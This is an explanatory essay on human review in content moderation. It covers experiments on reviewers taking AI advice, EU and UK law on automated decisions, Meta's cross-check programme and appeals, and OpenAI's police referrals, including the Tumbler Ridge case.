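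In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to decide in advance when to trust a model. Each searched for a keyword, looked at how the model classified comments containing it, and kept the keyword as a rule if the classifications seemed sound. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model classified it as toxic. A control group wrote plain keyword rules like AutoModerator's, which report every comment containing the word.

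The crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise than it was alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on unfamiliar comments from Reddit. The combination also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was so much weaker that people did as well by ignoring it. Participants who also saw a list of the words the model relied on did worse on Reddit than those who wrote plain rules, at least when the researchers scored each person's rules as a set. The experiment measured precision more than recall, since comments outside the rules went unreported. Precision also mattered to volunteer moderators on a Reddit community where the team tried a version of its model. They asked the team to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments.

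Neither of these studies involved professionals, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 experienced Snapchat moderators and had each judge 2,400 posts. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw the text with the relevant words labelled, for example as the target of the attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

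The marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of an average of about 18 seconds. Over 600 posts, that is roughly 13 minutes. Quoting the rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. This was true even for the harmless posts presented as violations and the violations with wrong explanations (each a tenth of the total), where automation bias would have shown up.

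This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset because the best model of the time was too unreliable, and the researchers edited the wrong explanations to avoid obvious blunders. The moderators already knew the policy well. Calabrese and colleagues contrast them with crowdworkers in an earlier study, where wrong explanations could change people's minds about whether a post was hateful. Competence may protect reviewers from bad advice, although nobody has run the same test on both groups.

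### Experiments with LLM advice

LLMs can argue fluently for a decision, which makes their mistakes more persuasive. The form of their advice also matters a lot. In an experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, lay people reported illegal posts with an assistant's help. When the assistant was wrong, 46.0% of the people who saw a single suggestion still chose the correct legal provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments for and against several provisions. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

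In the formula, these percentages make c 0.46 and s 0.133 for the single suggestion, and c 0.74 and s 0.18 for the arguments. People with the single suggestion would make fewer errors than the assistant alone only if it was wrong more than about 22% of the time. With the arguments, the break-even point is about 20%. If the assistant was wrong 10% of the time, people would be wrong 17% of the time with the single suggestion and 19% with the arguments. Trained moderators would presumably spoil fewer correct answers than lay people choosing among unfamiliar laws, so the break-even points for a real queue should be lower.

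People were much better at resisting a wrong suggestion when it was legally irrelevant than when it named a closely related offence. Better legal classification did not make people more restrained. When the assistant suggested a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw the single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

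Work outside moderation helps explain these results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence, and they could see its two best answers. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

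*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. Showing them the evidence an AI assistant had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the assistant judged correctly and did not significantly change it on claims the assistant misjudged. No other kind of help had both effects. For moderation, this suggests showing a reviewer the earlier messages in a thread or the meaning of a slang word, and withholding the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view.

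Evidence is useful to a reviewer only if it could change the decision. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it improves on the best result a person could achieve from the machine's recommendation alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of posts with a certain score are violations, and that a wrongful removal does 4 units of harm and a missed violation 1. Removing all of these posts then does an average of 0.4 units of harm per post. Suppose also that 15% of the posts quote an insult to answer it, and that only 40% of those break the rule. A reviewer who can see which posts do this can leave them up and remove the rest, which lowers the average harm to 0.1. Telling the reviewer that a post contains an insult would have no value, because the score already reflects that.

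Guo and colleagues trained an LLM to find the useful kind of information, and report that it improved people's decisions in a preregistered moderation experiment. They also cite a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an exception, in which people checked whether court rulings against absent defendants met a series of requirements. People with an AI assistant generally did better than either people without one or the assistant alone. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. This kind of help may suit checking a document against separate requirements better than reaching a single verdict on an ambiguous joke.

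Advice can also change whose side a moderator takes. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People who judged alone showed five biases towards the more powerful party, for instance in response to a threat of punishment or an offer of compensation. For people who also saw suggestions labelled as AI, the researchers count four biases as weaker and one as gone, but one as stronger and one as new. The researchers had prepared these suggestions as high-quality advice based on human moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows what good advice under an AI label can do. An actual model might introduce biases of its own. No group saw the same advice under a human label, so the effect of the label can't be separated from that of the advice.

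Letting people commit to an answer before the machine responds also protects their independence. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), 893 people wrote notes adding context to political posts, in the style of X's Community Notes. GPT-4 then supported, restated or argued against each note, and the writer revised it. Among writers who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments were the most likely to improve the note, as judged by a separate group of Democrats and Republicans. But writers were less inclined to engage with counterarguments. A reviewer deciding whether to remove a post has a different task and much less time, so a service would have to reserve such exchanges for difficult cases.

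All of these experiments were short compared with a moderator's job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight gets worse with time when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention, and those who rely on the software for long enough lose the skills they would need to correct it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Moderators face the same risk, and the mistakes they confirm when tired can end up in the classifier's training data.

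### Apparent human involvement

A user who receives a decision usually can't tell whether anyone read the post. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, treat this as a problem separate from whether a person was involved. They combine the two questions in a grid:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems to be involved | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
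| No person seems to be involved | Faux automation | Full automation |

"Skeuomorphic" describes a design that imitates an older object, like a phone app that looks like a paper notebook. A moderation example would be software that rejects an appeal and signs the reply "Sam from the review team". An example of faux automation would be an "AI filter" that sends difficult decisions to contractors without telling the user.

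Both kinds of mismatch make a decision harder to contest. A user who believes Sam considered their explanation may give up, even though nobody has read it. A user who believes software made the mistake may complain about the classifier when the problem is an instruction to the contractors. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that the public can't sensibly debate whether to automate a task if it doesn't know who performs it now. Companies have reasons to create both mismatches, since software that seems human reassures users and a claim of full automation attracts investors.

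The grid leaves out a case that is probably common on large platforms, as its creators partly acknowledge. Users may know that a person is involved but misjudge what that person does. If a contractor approves several hundred removals in a batch, the statement "a member of our team reviewed your post" is arguably true but misleading.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

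Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, a company cannot escape the article just by having an employee click "approve". Someone who routinely applies the machine's decisions without influencing them does not count as human involvement. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from a person with the "authority and competence to change the decision". These requirements directly cover two of the conditions for meaningful review. The others follow fairly naturally, since a reviewer with four seconds and no context has little influence on the result.

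In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the article's scope in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

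The judgment concerned a credit score that one company passed to another. By analogy, a classifier's score could be the real decision if reviewers almost always follow it, particularly when an outside company supplies the classifier. The reasoning applies less clearly when one platform both calculates the score and employs the reviewer, though the 2018 test leads to much the same question about the reviewer's influence in that case.

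The District Court of Amsterdam applied Article 22 to content moderation in July 2024. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology expert, harder to find in search after he posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision because X had not shown that a person was meaningfully involved. It considered the decision significant because Mekić used the account for his work. X therefore had to explain the logic behind the restriction. The ruling came from a court of first instance and concerned one professional's account, so it does not establish that every hidden post falls under Article 22. Removing a single joke would probably not be significant enough.

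In February 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on content moderation that told services to check whether their systems make solely automated decisions with significant effects and, if so, to apply the safeguards of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced that article with provisions that permit most solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or religion. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so the quality of the review matters at least as much as before.

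In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The DSA's separate rule on complaints applies regardless of how significant the decision was.

### Does requiring a person make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with research findings. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool that would be unacceptable by itself, assign an employee to oversee it, and blame the employee when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first justify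 using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then give the public a say on the proposal.

The first claim now looks too broad. The people checking default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes, and bad explanations did not measurably mislead the Snapchat moderators. But both groups worked in conditions that a company would have to provide deliberately, and a rule that only requires a person to be involved does not ensure any of them.

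Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of Green's diagnosis and propose better design as the remedy. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and help overseers keep track of what the software is doing. They also want employers to rotate staff and keep their skills in practice. These measures answer Green only if companies pay for them, and a moderation vendor paid per post processed has little reason to slow its staff down.

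Another reply is that someone who loses an account may deserve a hearing from a person, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. But Green's second claim still applies when a company offers that hearing as proof that its system makes few mistakes.

His proposal also fits governments better than platforms. An agency can often do without a risk score, but a service with billions of posts a day can't do without software, so avoiding automation is rarely an option. His demand for evidence still applies to platforms. Before claiming that its reviewers protect users, a platform would publish what share of the software's mistakes they catch and what share of its correct decisions they overturn.

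## Cases passed up to specialists

An ordinary reviewer has less than a minute for each post and no power to make exceptions to the rules, so they can't check every case properly. Platforms escalate the hardest cases to specialists with more time, knowledge and authority. The platform starts an escalation, usually before the decision is final and often without the user finding out, whereas a user starts an appeal by objecting to a decision.

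Specialists also have more freedom than ordinary reviewers, who apply written guidelines. A specialist may interpret a rule or depart from it, for example by leaving up a photograph of corpses because it documents a war crime. Meta calls some of these judgements "context-specific decisions" and reserves them for certain teams because, it says, quality and consistency suffer when larger groups of reviewers make them. An ordinary reviewer may therefore recognise that a post deserves an exception but lack the authority to grant it.

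Danger to someone's life is the clearest reason to escalate a case, and it often raises the question of whether to call the police. Another reason is that a mistake would seriously harm the user. At Meta, disabling an account for too many violations generally prompts a further review. Prominent users get extra attention because many people see their posts, and perhaps because their complaints reach the newspapers. A case may also be escalated because a rule is unclear, and the specialist's answer can then become guidance for everyone else. During a war or a coup, a slogan's meaning can change faster than anyone can rewrite the guidelines, so Meta has specialised reviewers who follow major world events.

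### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme, which delayed the removal of the Pakistani video, began as a form of escalation based on who had posted. The public learned of its scale in 2021 from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the system "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the rules. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the programme covered millions of accounts, including celebrities' and politicians', and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

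Meta defended its cross-check programme as protection against wrongful removals, and asked the Oversight Board to review it. Wrongful removals are a real problem. Meta told the Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. In late 2021 Meta added a second branch to cross-check, which selects posts for their content, regardless of who wrote them.

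In its December 2022 opinion, the Board concluded that Meta had chosen the protected users largely for business reasons. The criteria for getting on the list were clear for business partners and government leaders but less clear for journalists and civil society groups. Listed users' posts stayed up during review, which took more than five days on average, and the programme had a backlog. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. This is the most damaging finding, because accuracy was the main argument for the programme.

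While specialists review a post, the service must decide whether to leave it up or hide it. Suppose that the post would reach a share v of its audience before they decide. With p, W and M as before (the probability of a violation and the harms of a wrongful removal and a missed violation), leaving the post up has an expected harm of vpM, and hiding it has an expected harm of v(1 − p)W. The v cancels out, so the cut-off is still W / (W + M), and a longer wait increases both expected harms without changing which choice is better. With the earlier weights of W = 4 and M = 1, which might suit political speech, the post should stay up unless it is more than 80% likely to break a rule. Severity is a strong reason to hide a post. For a threat against a named person, with W = 1 and M = 9, the service should hide anything more than 10% likely to break a rule. A large following raises both harms, since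 more people lose a lawful post and more people see a harmful one, so fame alone is a weak reason to leave a post up.

The Board reached similar conclusions. It asked Meta to remove or hide severe content during the extra review, and not to protect users solely because of celebrity or follower count. Of the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, refused five and said it would study one. Meta said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review finished. It also promised to clear the backlog, use reviewers who speak the content's language wherever possible, and separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for the public interest as far as possible.

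Meta refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract attackers and encourage people to game the system. It also refused to let users apply for protection or to publish how many views rule-breaking posts collected while awaiting review. Its legal and partnerships teams were deciding who qualified for three of the list's six categories, and its operations staff for the other three. Meta declined to require a second employee to approve each addition because of the cost, though it requires two reviewers to add an image to some of its matching lists.

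In April 2024, Meta renamed the programme's branch for listed users Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. In the content-based branch, the earlier reviewer's decision takes effect if the extra review takes too long. Meta said it would explore doing the same for listed users when volumes rise sharply. Specialists could then still intervene, but their approval would no longer be required.

Most of Meta's reply consists of promises, and the company would not commit to publishing particular figures on the programme. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the programme's decisions have improved. The Pakistani case counts in its favour, but Meta would probably have removed an identical post from an unlisted account. The content-based branch might have caught it, though when Meta replied to the Board, reviewers in that branch could not yet make context-specific decisions.

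### Human review of chatbot conversations

Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and the most serious decision a specialist makes about them is whether to tell someone outside the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can lead to a call to the police. OpenAI first uses classifiers, reasoning models, matching lists and blocklists to look for signs of harm in what users write and do. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation and the surrounding messages, and consider any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case.

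A smaller number of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal bans, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral, and a later correction would not undo a police visit.

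OpenAI used to describe this step more tentatively. In August 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* stated only that the company "may" refer cases to the police when they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that even this limited policy angered many users.

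OpenAI has since added a less drastic option for self-harm cases. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a user can name an adult whom the company may alert. The user first sees a warning that this could happen. A small team then reviews the situation and decides whether to send the contact a brief notice.

OpenAI's description is vague about the criteria but more detailed than Meta's 2026 plan for AI enforcement. That plan keeps people involved in reports to the police but does not explain when they would make a report.

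### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school, then herself, according to police. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that the company's automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but, O'Leary wrote, "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In an earlier statement, quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it avoids referring too many people because an unannounced police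 visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

Less is certain about the company's internal discussion. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises a later Journal report that some employees saw a risk of real violence and wanted to alert the authorities, but that the company's leaders decided against it.

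Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that victims and witnesses suing OpenAI allege the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that Lehane took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. Kwon says the investigators and the legal department report to him.

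After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave the police that information too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged her.

O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for staff to see an imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The letter doesn't give the exact date of the change, but if the new criteria were in force before 10 February, reviewing old bans again might have brought the account to the police in time. The Canadian government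 later asked OpenAI to re-examine cases it had already flagged, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. But those visits are also a reason to refer more cases, because the police could have considered them together with the conversations, which they didn't know about. The staff at OpenAI who could read the conversations presumably didn't know about the visits, since a specialist at a chatbot company has more context than a classifier but still sees only one part of a person's life.

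### How readily to call the police

According to Mint's summary, OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and decide what to refer. The company was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year. Investigators wanted many more, while the legal team put more weight on privacy. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his own school and uploaded a map of it. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone, so the decision not to report him looks better than the same decision about the Tumbler Ridge user. But staff could hardly have known which of the two would act.

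Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, more than 25 times the earlier figure. The looser criteria probably explain much of the rise, though changes in detection or user numbers could also have contributed.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects wider reporting to catch more innocent people. He told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had already ensnared parents who photographed their child in the bath. Because few people who write about violence are planning any, even careful specialists will make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 2,000 escalated users are planning an attack:

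| | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criteria: catch 80% of planners, wrongly refer 5% of others | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Loose criteria: catch 95% of planners, wrongly refer 15% of others | 19 | 297 | 6% |

Under the loose criteria, the police visit three more planners and 198 more people who were planning nothing, or 66 for each extra planner. Many people would accept that if the police could prevent a massacre and a mistaken visit did little harm, but neither is certain. A visit may go badly, and people who fear one may stop talking about violent thoughts, even with a chatbot that could encourage them to get help. Even before any visit, people lose some privacy when an employee reads their conversation, whether or not the employee then dismisses the flag.

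After a referral, the decision passes to people who may see less of the conversation than OpenAI's reviewers did. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether he or the chatbot had introduced an idea.

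### Who has the last word

Specialists need authority to be useful, but a company can have its own reasons to want a particular answer. Removing a business partner's post may cost Meta money, and a police referral may embarrass OpenAI. The Oversight Board wanted the staff who handle posts of public importance to be free of business considerations and outside the public policy team's chain of command. Meta agreed only in part. It pointed out that its operations staff, who manage much of the cross-check list, already have a separate reporting line. But it kept the public policy team as one of several groups they can consult, and conceded that all its teams ultimately answer to the same leadership. The dispute over Lehane's alleged role at OpenAI concerns the same kind of influence.

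Outsiders have learned more about cross-check than about OpenAI's referrals, because the Board could question Meta and publish some of the answers. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. As Rijo notes, it has not committed to including referral counts by country, and it published its third-quarter figure without the number of threats against specific people or the number of arrests that followed. Even those numbers would not show how many dangerous users OpenAI decided not to report. An outside examiner would have to read a sample of the cases that specialists closed to judge that.

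Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only people who make money from these safety systems are examining them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. A legal duty would make the criteria public, although a company facing penalties for not reporting threats might refer almost everything and leave the police to sort through the referrals. British Columbia has joined those suing OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). For now, these lawsuits may reveal more than OpenAI's own reports, because they could force the company to disclose who made the decision in June 2025 and what the investigators had advised.

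## Appeals

Users seldom learn that a specialist has looked at their case, but they can usually appeal the result. In an appeal, an affected user asks for a decision to be reviewed. That user may have written a removed post, lost an account, or reported a post that the service left up. What an appeal can achieve depends on how the second review differs from the first.

### What a second look can correct

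Suppose a nurse posts a photograph that shows how to check a breast for lumps, and software removes it as nudity. The rule has an exception for health education, so the removal is a mistake. The service could handle her appeal in four ways:

| Kind of appeal | What is new | Mistakes it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same question asked again | Nothing: the same software or reviewer sees the same photograph | Slips, such as a wrong click |
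| A fresh decision by someone else | A decision-maker who doesn't know the first answer | Misjudgements that the newcomer doesn't share |
| A decision with new information | The nurse's explanation, or evidence that she attaches | Mistakes that came from missing context |
| Review by an outside body | A decision-maker who doesn't work for the company | Readings of the rule that suit the company, and sometimes the rule itself |

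A service can combine these options, for instance by passing the nurse's explanation to a new reviewer. Repeating the original check is the weakest option, because a classifier that scored the photograph 0.97 will normally give it the same score again.

An internal appeal can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but it can't change the rule itself. If a rule has no exception for health education, a new reviewer has to uphold the removal of a health-education photograph even if they understand its purpose. An outside body can criticise the rule if its mandate allows, as the Oversight Board does when it recommends policy changes to Meta, but the company still has to rewrite it. Internal appeals can help indirectly if someone counts them, because a rule-writer who notices that two hundred nurses have appealed may add the exception.

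Faulty software is just as hard to correct one appeal at a time. Facebook once required people to use the name on their credit card or driving licence, and its systems kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that many of them appealed, and that a man called Lance Brown Eyes got his name back. Facebook did not change the systems until the community took the story to the press. Similarly, 98% of the users who appealed over the Colombian police cartoon won, but the image stayed on Meta's matching list.

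Some faults don't show up in any single appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues cite researchers at Instagram who found that the accounts of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour were 50% more likely to be automatically disabled. A user who loses an account sees only that one decision and may think it was bad luck. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore distinguish appeals from contestability, by which they mean building in ways for users to shape how a system decides.

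### The right to complain under the DSA

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of medium-sized and large platforms a right to complain to the platform. According to *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024), they can contest the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account, the loss of income from their content, or a refusal to act on a report. The right doesn't cover warning labels, and users who lose a post because of a formal order from a public authority generally have to challenge the order itself.

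The user who posted something and the person who reported it can both complain about the same decision. If a platform removes three photographs from a reported album of ten, the user who posted the album can ask for those three back, and the person who reported it can ask for the other seven to come down. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay when a complaint shows that the decision was wrong. Husovec infers that a platform can at first only disable a post and must keep a copy for the six months in which users may complain, because otherwise it would have nothing to restore.

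Platforms must give each complainant a reasoned decision and information about other remedies. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to make these decisions under the "supervision" of suitably qualified people and "not solely" by automated means.

Article 20 can be read as requiring a person to decide every complaint, in which case human approval is required. It can also be read as requiring people only to supervise the system that decides complaints. On that reading, a power to intervene may be enough, and software could reject a complaint that nobody has read.

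### Must a person read every complaint?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the second reading. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The wording allows it. "Supervision" can take place at a high level, without anyone examining each complaint. In Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the words "are subject to human review" describe complaint-handling systems rather than complaints.
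2. The DSA hardly explains what human review is for, so interpreters have to supply a purpose. Griffin and Stallman start from the purposes that Crootof and colleagues identified. They reject preserving jobs, since moderation is often badly paid and distressing, and set accountability aside because other parts of the DSA cover it. They also doubt that a hurried glance from an underpaid worker does much for a user's dignity. That leaves correcting errors and bias, giving reasons, and helping users deal with the system.
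3. People can't serve those purposes by reviewing every contested decision. In one three-month period YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Even the contested fraction would overload the staff, and overloaded reviewers are more prone to automation bias.
4. With enough reviewers, the individual rulings still wouldn't form a consistent body of precedent, because posts vary so much and platforms keep revising their guidelines.
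5. Systematic checks would do more good. A smaller, better-trained and better-paid staff could examine representative samples of decisions, find out what triggered them and correct the software. If the software confused news about terrorism with recruitment material, one correction could help many users.

They conclude that human review under Article 20 should mainly aim to improve the system. They make an exception for users who lose their whole account, because the economic, reputational and emotional harm can be severe. Those users should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, except perhaps in cases of spam or duplicate accounts. If a classifier caused a wrongful account removal, the person handling the appeal should also make sure the classifier learns from the error, for example by having its training examples relabelled.

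The wording is the weakest part of the argument that supervising the system as a whole is enough. Article 20(6) applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 concerns the reasoned decision that each complainant receives. If software alone rejected a complaint, that decision is hard to describe as "not solely" automated, however closely staff watched the system. On the other hand, "supervision" would be an odd word for deciding every case personally. Both readings are possible, but the text seems to favour some human involvement in each decision.

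Husovec comes closer to the stricter reading. He writes that the reasoned decisions "must be overseen by humans", and he expects at least a proper response to the user's objections. He does not say that a person must read every complaint. A reply that addressed the user's arguments used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had read them, but an LLM can now write such a reply.

Whether human review of every complaint is practical depends on how many users complain and how long each complaint takes. If users contested 1% of those 1.16 billion comments, there would be 11.6 million complaints in three months. If each reviewer handled 700 a day, about the pace of ordinary moderation, 280 reviewers could get through them in 60 working days. At ten minutes per complaint, the work would take about 4,000 reviewers. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000, so a very large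 company could probably afford this, though it would be an expensive way to restore comments. A company that had to involve a person in every case would more likely choose the faster pace, and get the cursory review that Griffin and Stallman warn about.

Checking only a sample of rejected complaints can leave some users with wrong decisions. Suppose software rejects 12,000 complaints, and staff check a random sample of 600 and find that 60 were wrongly rejected. That implies about 1,200 wrong rejections in total, but staff would have identified only 60. To find the rest, the platform would also have to correct the software and run the old complaints again. If it only corrected the software, future users would get better decisions, but the remaining wrong rejections would stand.

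The exception for accounts is sensible because losing a business page is much worse than using a few minutes of someone's time. But a photographer whose posts are all demoted for six months may lose as much income as one whose account is suspended for a week, so the distinction between penalties on accounts and penalties on posts is not always clear.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and examined how it handles appeals. In October 2025 it announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. The case did not depend on who reads the appeals.

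Facebook and Instagram users could neither explain why they were appealing nor provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Someone locked out of a Facebook page, for example, couldn't attach a document to prove it was theirs. In effect, Meta was repeating its first decision or, at best, making a new one based on the same material.

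Meta agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made these commitments binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will then be able to give Meta new information, which should help it correct some mistakes it would miss if it only reviewed the same post again.

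The commitments spared Meta a possible fine, but the Commission told the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, also quotes Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that documents online censorship. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence users attach and what part automation will play. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

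A text box for explaining an appeal is of limited use to people who don't know what they are accused of, because they may guess wrong and spend the whole explanation answering a different accusation. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Meta was suspending the accounts of organisations and individuals without giving a clear reason.

### Did anyone read the appeal?

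Two German creators, with about 390,000 and 820,000 Instagram followers, lost their accounts in 2026 and appealed. Meta told both that it would not restore the accounts, but restored them after further objections and public pressure. Bellesa, an American maker of sex toys, also lost an appeal, and its account was still suspended in October. taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen* reports these cases and Meta's statement that it checks appeals automatically.

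Dimitratou accepts that software may suspend an account by mistake, but she sees a refusal to restore it on appeal as a sign of intent. Her inference would be stronger if a person at Meta had reviewed the appeal, since software may have repeated the original mistake. Meta denies that it targets particular groups.

Automatic checks are also hard to reconcile with Meta's 2026 plan for AI enforcement, in which the company promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if software handles the first round of appeals and people decide only the cases that go further. A creator who receives a standard refusal can't tell which stage the appeal reached, and outsiders can't tell from the refusal whether staff supervised the decision as Article 20(6) requires.

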